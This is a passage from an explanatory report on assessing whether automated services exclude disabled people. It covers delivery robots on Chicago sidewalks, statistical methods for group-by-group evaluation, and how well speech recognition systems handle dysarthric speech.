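The arithmetic in the last row is correct, but the comparison is easy to misuse. A clinic that closes its desk and then compares the kiosk with having no check-in will find a benefit for people it has just made worse off. The right comparator depends on whether the desk would have closed without the kiosk. If the clinic closed the desk because the kiosk had arrived, the loss of the desk is part of the kiosk's effect. If the clinic could no longer pay receptionists, the kiosk did benefit 36 people.

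A separate comparison, with the best available alternative, shows whether the clinic chose well. An option counts as available only if the group can use it in practice, at a price and at hours that suit them. A list of cab companies with no free van would not count.

An evaluation can also mislead if it ends too early or starts too late. In the first months, while the desk is still open, evaluators might find that 36 people use the kiosk, 56 go to the desk and almost nobody has lost anything. The loss comes when the desk closes, perhaps after the evaluation has ended. A robotaxi study that began in 2023 would start too late, because its baseline would already include the damage that ride-hailing had done to ramp taxis.

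### Which outcome to count

One participant in the 2024 workshops used a power chair, had limited use of her hands, and wanted a robot to fetch her groceries. With a human helper, she could collect five items in about 20 minutes. When the roboticist working with her admitted that a robot would be slower, she said it would be fine if it took three times as long, because she disliked inconveniencing people and wanted to manage by herself. An assessment based on shopping time would therefore show the robot making her worse off, even though it would help her with what she cares about.

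An operator who chooses a single outcome will often pick one they already record, such as speed or completed orders. It helps to ask members of each group what they would lose or gain before choosing the measure, and to record whether people needed help. If ten of the 36 people who finish at the kiosk do so only because a stranger presses the buttons, a count of completed check-ins overstates how many can check in on their own.

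### Delivery robots and the people who meet them

Delivery robots carry meals along the sidewalk from restaurants to customers. Most people who encounter one are passers-by, who don't appear in the company's order records.

In 2019 a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh crossed a busy intersection and could not get onto the sidewalk because a robot was in the way. She described "sitting in the street as the traffic light turned green". Gavin MacGregor and Mischa Young, who retell her account in Policy Options, also cite a five-day study on the Northern Arizona University campus in 2021 that recorded 40 dangerous near misses between robots and pedestrians and 60 encounters of moderate risk, most of them the robots' fault. Like the complaints against Uber and Lyft, these counts do not give a rate. Toronto banned the robots from sidewalks and bicycle lanes in December 2021, after the city's accessibility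 committee raised safety concerns.

The 2024 interviews show why an obstacle that most pedestrians hardly notice can be serious. All 15 participants worried about the shortage of sidewalk space, and 14 reacted badly to a picture of several robots together. Some said they would leave the sidewalk to let a robot pass, but one warned that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass, and another wondered how to get back up. A robot that stops for safety may stop in a wheelchair's path, and turning a manual chair takes effort and time. Smaller robots frightened people less, but a wheelchair user might not see one until it was too close.

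Even so, 80% of the participants were interested in using delivery robots themselves. The same person could therefore gain as a customer and lose as a pedestrian. An assessor who treated customers and passers-by as separate groups would miss this.

The participants, mostly in their twenties and thirties, were reacting over video calls to pictures and a film. Their answers identify the harms to look for but cannot show how often those harms happen. The researchers also spoke to eight people who design or study robots. An engineer at a large company said that the company put "high impact, low effort" work first, and that accessibility gets lower priority when impact means the number of people affected.

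#### The Chicago pilot

Chicago's council approved a trial of delivery robots in 2022. One company, Coco, received its licence in November 2024, and a second, Serve Robotics, started in September 2025. According to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, the city's transport department wanted to find out whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other people on the sidewalk.

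That test compares the robots with delivery by car, which suits residents who suffer from traffic, and with a sidewalk with no robots, which suits pedestrians. The first comparison assumes that each robot replaces a car, but the City of Chicago (2022) described deliveries within a small radius of the restaurant or shop, and some of those customers might otherwise have walked or had their food brought by bicycle. In *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (1st Ward Newsletter, 2026), the ward's council member preferred a third comparison, accepting that deliveries add to congestion but calling for other kinds of small delivery vehicle.

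Josh Robertson, a North Side resident, started a petition to pause the trial after encountering a robot on a walk with his family. In it, he asks the city to publish its findings on safety and disability access, discuss them at a public hearing and set clear rules. The petition had more than 800 signatures when CBS News reported on it. Robertson also collected accounts from residents of 30 zip codes, including people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches. Obstruction was the most common complaint. Some people reported collisions, and one man needed stitches after a robot's flag struck his eyelid.

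The permits require the companies to report injuries. An injury count would include injuries that needed stitches but would miss the most common complaint, because a wheelchair user who waits in the road for a robot to move usually isn't hurt. Coco and Serve say they track safety issues, follow the city's rules and limit the robots to five miles per hour. In March 2026, a security camera recorded a robot crashing into a bus shelter. The camera's owner told Government Technology that the robots "don't really bother me". Another robot hit a shelter the same month.

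After a cluster of Coco robots blocked a sidewalk in September, the company told ABC7 Chicago that a deployment error had made several of them change route at once as they left their station. It apologised and said it had cleared them within minutes and added safeguards. A few minutes is a long wait for somebody stuck at the bottom of a curb ramp, even if it matters little to the company's delivery times.

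Neither the petition nor the ward's survey shows how many people the robots obstruct. In the survey, 83.7% of respondents strongly opposed further expansion, but people with strong feelings are the most likely to reply. The council member stopped both companies from expanding in the ward and let Coco keep its existing area, but the trial is still growing elsewhere. In December 2026, CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reported that Serve had entered three more neighbourhoods, with over 48,000 residents. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) also noted that the trial will end after May 2027 unless the council acts. Before then, the city could send observers to count how often robots block wheelchair users and other pedestrians, on streets with robots and on similar streets without them.

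#### When the obstacle also gives warnings

Coco's robots may also help some pedestrians. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) described the company's plan to share its records of sidewalk hazards with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. When a robot meets an obstacle, Coco's system classifies it and estimates how long it will last. A fallen electric scooter might stay on the map for six hours and construction work for a week, while a structural fault stays until the city repairs it. The next robot to pass checks whether the obstacle is still there. BlindSquare gives a spoken warning about 10 metres before the user reaches the obstacle, and users can report that the way is clear.

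The plan covers all six cities where Coco operates, including Chicago. It could also help wheelchair users. In the Venice Beach district, Los Angeles built new curb ramps at three places where Coco's data showed they would connect a whole neighbourhood.

The warnings will sometimes be wrong. Someone may pick up the scooter after ten minutes, or drop another one just after the robot has passed, so a blind pedestrian cannot take silence to mean that the path is clear. Also, only people who use the app benefit, but any blind pedestrian may meet a robot. Gioino reports roughly 90,000 downloads across 190 countries, which is a poor guide to the number of regular users in those six cities. MacGregor and Young list the risks of meeting a robot as tripping, a damaged cane and a guide dog that struggles to find a way round.

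The assessment should therefore include blind pedestrians both as people the warnings help and as people the robots obstruct. The value of the robots' data also depends on the comparison. The data is a clear improvement on the outdated maps that Coco says many cities hold, but a city could get much of the same information without the robots, though less often, by paying for a regular sidewalk survey.

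### Treviranus's objection to group averages

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, objects that disabled people differ too much from one another for group averages to protect them. Software that learns from data works best on the patterns most common in that data. A wheelchair user who is far from the average for the whole population may be just as far from the average for wheelchair users, in which case a good score for the group doesn't show that the software works for that person.

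Treviranus illustrates this with software meant to guide driverless cars through intersections. She tested it with a friend who propels herself backwards in her wheelchair with her feet, and the software chose to drive on. After its developers added more data about wheelchair users, it made the same wrong choice with greater confidence, because most of them travel forwards.

Her view shaped Canada's standard on accessible and equitable AI, CAN-ASC-6.2, because she chaired the committee that wrote it. OCAD U, with which her centre is affiliated, says the committee consisted of people who had themselves experienced barriers and opportunities created by AI. Accessibility Standards Canada says the standard is urgent because disabled people are diverse and face "systems designed to favour statistical averages". It concedes that precise, testable specifications make compliance easier to check,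 but considers disabled people's needs and circumstances too changeable for such specifications. The standard is therefore a general framework, and later parts will add to it.

Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence* describes a standard that sets broad duties for organisations that develop, buy, deploy or oversee AI, covering their procedures and results. The standard is voluntary, and no Canadian authority can enforce it. Its flexibility suits people whom a fixed test would overlook, but also makes it harder for an outsider to show that a company has not met the standard.

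The main reply to Treviranus is that nobody can show a pattern of exclusion without grouping people. If a robot blocks one wheelchair user, the company can call it an accident, and it may be right. If robots block 30 of every 100 wheelchair users who pass them but only three of every 100 other pedestrians, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Giving up groups would also suit companies that rank repairs by the number of people affected, because each excluded person's problem would count as a single case and rank low.

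Both arguments hold if assessors use groups for a limited purpose. A bad result for a group is good evidence of exclusion, but a good result is much weaker evidence that the service works for any particular member. Results for small groups need careful interpretation. An assessor can therefore publish the group's results alongside a description of each complete failure, and create a new group when several failures share a cause. People who fit no group still need another way to use the service. A staffed desk open to anyone who asks would let them do so without explaining to the receptionist why the kiosk doesn't work for them.

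## Measuring performance group by group

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for each subgroup instead of as one average. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, credit the name to a 2021 paper by Barocas and colleagues on the choices involved in designing such evaluations. In a well-known earlier example, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial gender-classification software. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) note in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that the study revealed accuracy gaps that appeared only when characteristics were examined in combination.

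The assessor sets the groups and measures in advance. Most of the difficulty comes from small groups, so the assessor recruits extra people from them. Each group's result is reported with a confidence interval, the range of values consistent with the data. The published results should give both the gap between groups and the worst-served group's result.

### A test with 2,000 people

Suppose a railway asks 2,000 people to buy a ticket from a new touchscreen machine without help. Sixty of them have low vision (group A), 40 have a hand tremor (group B), and the other 1,900 have no impairment that affects the task.

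| Group | Testers | Succeeded | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 1,900 | 1,824 | 96% | 95% to 97% |
| Group A, low vision | 60 | 55 | 92% | 82% to 96% |
| Group B, tremor | 40 | 20 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 1,899 | 95% | 94% to 96% |

The overall rate is close to the main group's because that group supplies 95% of the testers. If everybody in group B had failed, the overall rate would still have been 94%. If the railway had recruited equal numbers from the three groups, the same machine would have scored 79%. Chatbot rankings have the same weakness. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Defines "Best"?* that about 30% of the questions on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by people's votes between two answers, concerned programming and AI. A chatbot's overall rank there depends heavily on how well it serves software developers.

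For a success rate p among n people, the simplest 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For group B this gives 0.5 ± 0.155, or about 35% to 65%. The formula is unreliable for small groups with rates near 0% or 100%. It would put group A between 85% and 99%, for example, which is too optimistic. The table therefore uses a corrected version, the Wilson interval.

The gap between the main group and group B is 46 points, with an interval of about 31 to 61. The exact figure is uncertain, but people with tremors do much worse on this machine. The gap for group A is four points, with an interval from just below zero to 14, so the test cannot show whether people with low vision find the machine as easy as everyone else does or noticeably harder.

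Publishing only the gap would be a mistake, because a company can close it by making the service worse for the main group. If a redesign cut the main group's success rate to 70% and left group B at 50%, the gap would shrink from 46 points to 20 without helping anyone. Publishing only the worst group's level would not show whether other groups do better. If every group scores 50%, the machine probably has a general fault.

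### Whom to recruit, and how many

"Succeeded" could mean buying any ticket, buying the right one, or buying it before the train leaves. The railway should decide which meaning to use, and which groups to compare, before the test. Ferrara and colleagues warn that anyone who can freely choose the measure can hide real bias, and they ask auditors to report every measure they tried.

To find out how many people it needs, the railway can turn the interval formula round. For a margin of error m, the number is

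n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

With p = 0.5 and a margin of five points, n is about 385. A margin of ten points needs only 97 people, because doubling the margin cuts the required number of testers to about a quarter. If only 300 people with tremors live in the railway's area, testing 169 of them would give the five-point margin, since the sample would be a large share of the group. The smaller sample is enough only if the railway wants to draw conclusions about those 300 people and nobody else.

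Recruiting more people from small groups need not cost more. The railway could test 1,200 people from the main group and 400 from each of the others. At the same success rates, group B's margin of error would shrink from about 15 points to five, while the main group's would grow only from 0.9 points to 1.1. The raw average would be 86%, because disabled people would make up a far larger share of the sample than of the travelling public. To calculate the overall rate, the railway has to weight each group's result by its share of passengers, which gives 95% again if the original test matched those shares.

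### When there are not enough people

Some organisations deal with small groups by publishing nothing about them. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) describes the American national school assessment, which withholds the average score of any subgroup with fewer than 62 tested students. This keeps unreliable figures out of the news, but it also means small groups are left out of policy debates. Publishing the average with a wide uncertainty interval would at least let readers see how uncertain it is.

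#### Pooling information across groups

Statisticians who produce figures for small districts have long combined each district's own data with a prediction based on all the others. Kawano and colleagues apply the method to AI. First, a regression predicts each group's result from something known about every group. The final estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × the group's own result + (1 − w) × the predicted result

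w = σ²/(σ² + d)

Here d is the sampling variance of the group's own result, which is large when few people took part, and σ² measures how far groups' true results differ from their predictions. The estimate for a small group therefore depends more on the prediction.

For group B, d is 0.25/40, or 0.00625. Suppose the railway has tested 30 groups and the regression predicts 80% for people with tremors. Suppose also that groups are typically ten points away from their predictions, so σ² is 0.01. Then w is 0.62 and the pooled estimate is 62%, which is more stable than the raw 50% but 12 points higher. If a tremor creates a barrier that the regression misses, pooling hides part of the exclusion the railway was looking for. The railway should publish both figures.

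Kawano and colleagues tested their version on 68,371 ratings of chatbots' answers, which people had scored from 1 to 100. They divided the ratings into 63 groups, each combining a chatbot with a type of conversation, then sampled a tenth of the ratings and compared the estimates with the true averages. In the quarter of groups with the least precise results, intervals based on each group's own data were 15 points wide on average, and pooling reduced this to seven. Pooling may be less useful for people with different impairments, who may resemble one another less than these groups did.

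The method also needs good predictors. In a second test, on exam-style questions for a language model, pulling every group toward a common average barely helped. Most of the improvement came from adding information such as how earlier models had done on the same questions. For the ticket machine, a good predictor might be each group's success rate on the machine's previous model.

#### Testing the same people more than once

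If the 40 people in group B each buy five tickets, the railway has 200 attempts, but it hasn't learned as much as it would from 200 people. With m attempts by each of n people, the equivalent number of people is

nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two attempts by the same person. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 attempts are worth about 67 people, and the margin shrinks only from 15 points to 12. If everyone gets the same result every time, ρ is 1 and the extra attempts add no precision at all.

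But they do show whether the 50% means that half the group fails every time or that everyone fails half the time. People who always fail need another way to buy a ticket, while people who sometimes fail may manage on a second try. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard tool for such data, a mixed model, which estimates the group's rate and how far each person departs from it. The model moves the estimates for people with few attempts closer to the group's rate. The railway should also record the order of the attempts, because people get better with practice.

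#### Watching a few people closely

A few testers can be enough to show that a serious barrier exists. If people with tremors failed only 4% of the time, like the main group, the first two to try the machine would both fail in about one in 625 such tests. An observer can also see why they failed, perhaps because the screen timed out while they were steadying a finger.

A small trial can uncover a problem but cannot rule one out. If the first five people all buy their tickets from the machine, the group's true failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

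### What can be concluded about very small groups

Many auditors flag any gap above a fixed size, such as ten points, regardless of how many people it was measured on. Ferrara and colleagues tried this rule on COMPAS, a set of records used to study predictions of reoffending. They split the data at random 20 times, training and testing a model each time. For one small group, the rule found unfairness in about half of the splits, though only the random split had changed. On a second dataset, about incomes, the rule missed a small gap in a large group, though the gap was too consistent to be chance. Ferrara's thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), describes these two errors as false alarms in small groups and missed detections in large ones.

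Their alternative tests whether the gap's interval excludes zero. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable results, it calculates the interval with the ordinary formula. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which works at any sample size. Group B has only 20 of each, so it would need the Bayesian one.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated when a group is too small to show a disadvantage. If software turns down 30% of all applicants, a group of ten shows a significant disadvantage only when at least six are turned down. If it turns down half, at least nine of the ten must be turned down. If it turns down 90%, no group of fewer than 35 can show a significant disadvantage, even when the software rejects every member. Exclusion from a ticket machine that nearly everyone else can use is therefore far easier to detect than bad treatment that most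 people receive.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the same idea into a score that counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise cannot explain. A gap whose interval includes zero adds nothing to the score, and any other gap adds the distance from zero to the nearer end of its interval. Group A would score zero and group B about 31 points. A developer who trains software to lower this score, instead of the raw gap, is less likely to reduce the software's accuracy by trying to close gaps that don't exist.

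If the score is published, though, a company can look better by testing fewer people. If the railway had tested eight people with tremors and four had succeeded, group B's rate would still be 50%, but the score would drop from 31 points to about 18. Anyone who publishes the score should publish the number of testers beside it.

Failing to find a gap does not show that there is none if the test could easily have missed it. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own software for approving medical treatment, uses a sensible rule. It accepts that a group has no meaningful gap only if the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting one, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive. By that rule, the railway cannot say that its machine works equally well for people with low vision. It tested 60 of them, but would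 have needed more than 150 to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shortfall.

Formulas for confidence intervals and statistical tests also become less reliable as groups shrink. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital, and looked for groups in which one model was much better than the other. In simulations with groups of 25 and no real difference, the method reported a difference 60.6% of the time, about twice as often as theory predicted. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time in groups of ten, and came close to 95% only in groups of about 50 or more. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, switches to a different interval for one common measure when a group has 50 members or fewer.

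### Testing many groups at once

Each extra group tested adds another chance of a false alarm. If a railway tests 20 groups for which the machine works equally well, using a 5% significance threshold for each, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false gap. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, group B's interval widens to about 28% to 72%, which is still far below the main group's 96%, but a milder problem could easily go undetected.

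Adu Bonsu's results show that few reliable findings may remain after an assessor allows for sample size and multiple comparisons. He listed 158 groups in advance and had 50,650 patients in the main test, but only 36.5% of the groups for which he could do the calculation were large enough for reliable conclusions. The share was 75% for groups defined by one characteristic, 31% for combinations of two, and zero for combinations of three. The two models differed clearly in nine groups, but no group met the full standard for high priority, with or without the correction for multiple comparisons. His ranking of the groups barely correlated (0.03) with the size of the gaps in a second set of patients. A railway that used such a ranking to decide which barriers to repair first might be responding to random variation.

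A strict correction makes sense before anyone publicly accuses a company of discrimination, but it is less suited to a search for barriers. A false alarm leads to a few more tests, while a missed barrier may shut people out for years. The railway can use the first round as a screen, look into every group with a suspicious result, and then test those groups again with new people. The correction in the second round has to cover only the retested groups.

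An assessor who finds a group in the data must test it on new people. Bi and colleagues explain that testing it on the same data will exaggerate the difference. A clustering program will produce clusters even if everyone is alike, and the clusters will differ on the features it used to sort people.

### Searching for groups that nobody listed

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* avoids this problem by finding groups in one set of chest X-rays and measuring them in another. The researchers used 223,228 images, split into sets for training, finding groups and testing. For each image, they combined the diagnostic software's prediction with a description from a separate image-recognition model. A clustering program then sorted the images into 15 groups, each with between 223 and 4,354 images in the test set.

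The share of enlarged hearts that the software caught varied far more across the discovered groups than across the usual categories. Across sex, age, race, the angle of the X-ray and similar categories, it ranged from 39% to 60%. Seven of the 15 discovered groups differed significantly from the rest on this measure after a Bonferroni correction.

Part of the wider range across the discovered groups comes from the method itself. Because the clustering uses the software's predictions, it can group images that the software nearly always calls enlarged. In one such group, the software caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy ones. A hospital would want to know about this failure, but the group reflects the software's output more than any shared trait of the patients.

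Other groups were easier to interpret. The group in which the software caught only 10% of the enlarged hearts contained many men with a high body mass index, and the researchers suggest that doctors check such patients themselves. Another group contained many images with pacemakers. After the researchers retrained the software to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Balanced accuracy gives sick and healthy patients equal weight. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement is uncertain. In some groups, the researchers could not identify any feature that the images shared, and they recommend that specialists examine them.

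A railway could search its machines' logs in the same way for patterns such as purchases that people abandon at the same screen. The search would still miss people who never touched a machine.

### Why the best possible predictor can perform unequally

Unequal accuracy across groups does not prove that software was built badly, though people often assume it does. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider an ideal predictor, which gives the true probability of the outcome for every person based on the available information. Even this predictor will usually be more accurate for some groups than others, because some groups contain more cases that are hard to predict.

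Suppose a clinic uses software to predict which patients will need a receptionist's help. If a patient needed help at every earlier visit or at none, the best possible prediction is right 95% of the time. If the patient's record is mixed, it is right 60% of the time. Suppose too that a mixed record means the same thing for every patient, but people with fluctuating conditions are more likely to have one.

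| Patients | Clear records | Mixed records | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable conditions | 900 | 100 | 91.5% |
| Fluctuating conditions | 500 | 500 | 77.5% |
| Everyone | 1,400 | 600 | 84.5% |

With the same records, no software could do better for the second group, so the clinic could equalise the two rates only by making its predictions worse for patients with stable conditions. But it may be able to remove the gap by collecting better information, for example by asking patients on the morning of the appointment.

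#### What reweighting adds

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether the mix of cases explains a gap. The assessor reweights the whole population to match the group's mix of cases, then compares its accuracy with the group's own. In the clinic, half the records in the fluctuating group are mixed, against 30% overall. Counting each mixed record 1.67 times and each clear one 0.71 times gives the whole population the same mix as the group. Its accuracy is then 77.5%, equal to the group's, so the mix of records accounts for the entire gap. If the software had been only 70% accurate for the group, the remaining 7.5 points of the gap would need a different explanation.

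The assessor should choose what to reweight by based on the direction of cause and effect. The clinic could reweight by patients' records because a given record implied the same chance of needing help in both groups. In other cases, the outcome produces the information, as when a disease causes symptoms. If a disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both, the assessor should reweight by who has it, provided that the software doesn't use group membership. If the same record or symptom means different things in different groups, neither method explains the gap, and giving the software each person's group should improve its predictions.

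Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on Californian census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. When the software predicted whether people earned over $50,000, differences in characteristics such as education and occupation explained much of the variation in performance. When it predicted who had public health insurance, those differences generally did not explain the variation, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group. Nobody knows the true causal structure behind either dataset, but stating the assumptions lets other people test or dispute them.

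Reweighting can also make a bad system look fair. If the clinic's software did no better than chance on mixed records, it would do equally badly on them in both groups, and the reweighted comparison would show no gap, even though people with fluctuating conditions would still suffer most of the errors. Similarly, an assessor who reweighted robotaxi passengers by whether they need a ramp would find that wheelchair users fare no worse than anyone else who needs one. The calculation would be correct, but its result would leave out the exclusion that the assessor set out to measure.

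#### When the data come from the wrong people

These measurements assume that the data represent the people who will use the service. In one of their simulations, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the people without the outcome, but only half of those with it in one group and a quarter in the other. If half of each group had the outcome, the selected data would show a rate of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. Software trained on these data would underestimate the outcome in both groups, and more so in the second. A test on the same data would not reveal the error, because the same people would be missing from the test.

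Selection does less damage when a person's chance of being in the data depends only on information that the software uses, because the best predictor for the selected people is then also the best for everyone. The bigger problem is selection that depends on the outcome itself, such as when people who failed to buy a ticket leave without answering the survey. The survey data alone can't show how many people left.

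Collecting more data in the same way does not correct a biased sample. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which answers that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as other answers. As the samples grew, the error in the average stayed the same while the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. If the railway cannot draw testers at random, it should at least say how it found them and who is likely to be missing.

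### From a gap to its cause and its consequences

A careful test of the ticket machine can show that people with tremors fail far more often than others, but not that the tremor is the reason. They may also be older on average, or have taken the test on a busier day. Adjusting for such differences can rule out some explanations. The evaluation of the treatment-approval software, for instance, used regression to account for some medical guidelines producing more errors than others. To identify the cause, the railway would do better to change one thing at a time. For example, it could double the time limit for a randomly chosen half of the attempts. If those attempts succeed more often, the time limit is at least part of the problem.

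The size of a gap is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Someone in group B who buys one ticket a year will fail, on average, once every two years. Someone in group A who buys a ticket every week will fail about four times a year, although the gap for group A is less than a tenth as large. How much harm a failure does depends on whether a ticket office is open nearby or the passenger misses the last train. Pfohl and colleagues similarly point out that accurate predictive software can still do harm, depending on how people act on its predictions.

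The 46-point gap also does not show that people with tremors are worse off than before, because that depends on how many of them could use the old machine. The railway would need to test the old machine too, preferably with the same 40 people and before it scraps the last one.

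## Voice systems: results by type and severity of speech impairment

A railway might add a microphone to its ticket machines so that people who cannot use the touchscreen because of tremors can ask for a ticket instead. Blind passengers would benefit too. But Parkinson's disease, a common cause of tremor, can also make speech quiet and mumbled, and passengers with these symptoms would still be unable to buy a ticket from the machine if it could not recognise their words.

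### Who gains from speaking to a machine

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) describes voice control as the most practical way for many people with motor impairments to use digital technology, and for some the only way. But the conditions that limit people's hands often affect their speech too. Dysarthria, which is unclear speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles, often accompanies cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. About 170 in every 100,000 people have dysarthria, including many who could benefit most from voice control.

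Speech recognition can both help and exclude the same deaf person. Captions let deaf people read what others are saying, and *EvolveCaptions* (2025) describes a live captioning system for deaf and hard-of-hearing users. But a deaf person who signs instead of speaking can't use a telephone line that accepts only speech. Error rates don't measure this exclusion because there is no speech to transcribe.

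Most research on voice systems counts transcription errors and does not measure what the systems let people do that they couldn't do before, so there is less evidence of gains than of failures. Error rates are a poor measure of those gains. Alsayegh and Masood point out that a system with a 30% error rate might be very useful to someone who had no other way to communicate, but frustrating to someone who expected better.

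### Eight commercial systems and eight speakers

The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I)/N

Here S is the number of wrong words in the transcript, D the number missing, I the number added and N the number of words spoken. For example, one speaker in Alsayegh and Masood's test said "The misguided souls have lost their way", and GPT-4o transcribed this as "The soldiers have lost." Of the seven words spoken, one is wrong and three are missing, so the error rate is 57%.

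Alsayegh and Masood first released their results in December 2025. They used recordings of five people with cerebral palsy and three with ALS from the TORGO collection, keeping 732 utterances of at least three words. On 17 and 18 September 2025, they sent these to eight commercial services. Four were conventional speech recognisers (AssemblyAI, Whisper and two versions of Deepgram Nova-3). The other four were multimodal language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), which process audio directly and might use context to work out unclear words. Nobody adapted any of the systems to the speakers' voices.

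| Dysarthria | Speakers | Utterances | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate | Transcripts with no errors, all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 195 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 87% |
| Moderate | 2 | 253 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 43% |
| Severe | 4 | 284 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 10% |

For mild dysarthria, most of the systems did about as well as they do on typical speech, where error rates are usually below 5%. For severe dysarthria, every system's error rate was above 51%, and the multimodal models did no better than the conventional ones.

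The mean error rate across the eight systems for severe dysarthria was about 62%, but 10% of the transcripts were perfect and 28% were useless, with an error rate of at least 100%. If errors struck each word independently at the mean rate, only about one in 800 seven-word sentences would be transcribed perfectly. Voice control may therefore work for some people and phrases even where the average error rate seems too high.

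Alsayegh and Masood also gave the multimodal models written instructions. Without them, GPT-4o wrote in a language other than English for 38 of the 284 utterances of severely dysarthric speech, and GPT-4o Mini did so for 54. For example, "Usually minus several buttons" became "Lygau mae sawl bacyns". When told to transcribe the English speech word for word, each model switched language at most 11 times. GPT-4o's error rate fell from 60% to between 53% and 55%, and GPT-4o Mini's fell from 66% to about 55%. A short instruction worked about as well as a long one that described dysarthric speech. The Gemini models rarely switched language and did not consistently benefit from the instructions. The long instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate for moderate dysarthria from 22.5% to 27.1%.

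The test shows that all eight services, at least as they stood in September 2025, can fail on severely dysarthric speech. However, it included only four speakers with severe dysarthria, who cannot represent everyone with the condition. AssemblyAI's error rates for them were 36%, 48%, 56% and 65%. Even if the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 32% to 71%. The test also doesn't establish which system is best, since Whisper had a lower error rate than AssemblyAI for one of the four. It left out one- and two-word utterances such as "yes" and "stop", which people often use to control devices.

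### A larger test of newer models

Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested 25 systems on 11,218 utterances from 437 people. The best, Qwen3-ASR, had an error rate of 13.4%. Two thirds of the utterances came from people with Parkinson's disease, for whom the rate was only 7.3%, and this lowered the overall figure considerably. The rate was 17.6% for people with ALS, 22.7% for people with Down syndrome and 33.3% for people with cerebral palsy. If the four conditions counted equally, the average would be 20.2%. All 25 systems have weights that anyone can download, so the test did not measure how well the newest commercial models would do.

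Moure and colleagues gave ten of the models each speaker's diagnosis and clinicians' ratings of their speech. This brought no meaningful improvement and often made results worse. The error rate of one model, Voxtral-Small, rose from 13.9% to 18.9%. It was 19.0% when the model was given the profile of someone with a different condition, so the model was reacting to the extra text itself rather than to what it said about the speaker.

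Further training worked much better. After Moure and colleagues trained Voxtral-Small on recordings of dysarthric speech, its error rate for speakers who were not in the training data was 6.7%, less than half the original rate. Both groups benefited, with the rate falling from 34.7% to 18.0% for people with cerebral palsy and from 7.5% to 3.7% for people with Parkinson's disease. The rate for the most severely impaired speech was still 62%, though that figure comes from only 21 utterances.

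### Where one severity band ends and the next begins

A company that reports results for "moderate" dysarthria has to define where "moderate" begins. *Something from Nothing* (2026), a paper on software that estimates severity, notes that speech datasets use different scales and that the boundaries between levels are ambiguous.

Moure and colleagues' data show how much the boundaries between severity levels matter. Clinicians rated several features of the speech from 1 (normal) to 7 (most severe). In one analysis, Moure and colleagues rounded each utterance's average rating to the nearest whole number. In another, they used three bands, and the counts imply that ratings above 2 were classed as moderate and those above 4 as severe.

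| Band | Utterances, ratings rounded | Utterances, bands cut at 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (1–2) | 9,630 | 7,304 |
| Moderate (3–4) | 1,578 | 3,893 |
| Severe (5–7) | 10 | 21 |

Qwen3-ASR's error rate for moderate dysarthria is 37% when ratings are rounded. The other bands move about 2,300 utterances with ratings just above 2 from mild to moderate. If those utterances have the average error rate for level 2, the moderate rate drops to about 22%. The same transcripts would therefore put a company that had promised a rate below 30% over its limit with rounded ratings but within it with the other bands.

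The label "severe" can also mean different things in different datasets. Whisper's error rate was 53% for TORGO's severe speakers. In Moure and colleagues' data, it was 48% at level 4, which they call moderate, and 81% at level 5. The recordings and scoring rules differ, so the match between TORGO's severe group and level 4 is rough, but a buyer who compared the two "severe" results would be comparing different kinds of speech.

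### Stuttering, aphasia and the correct transcript

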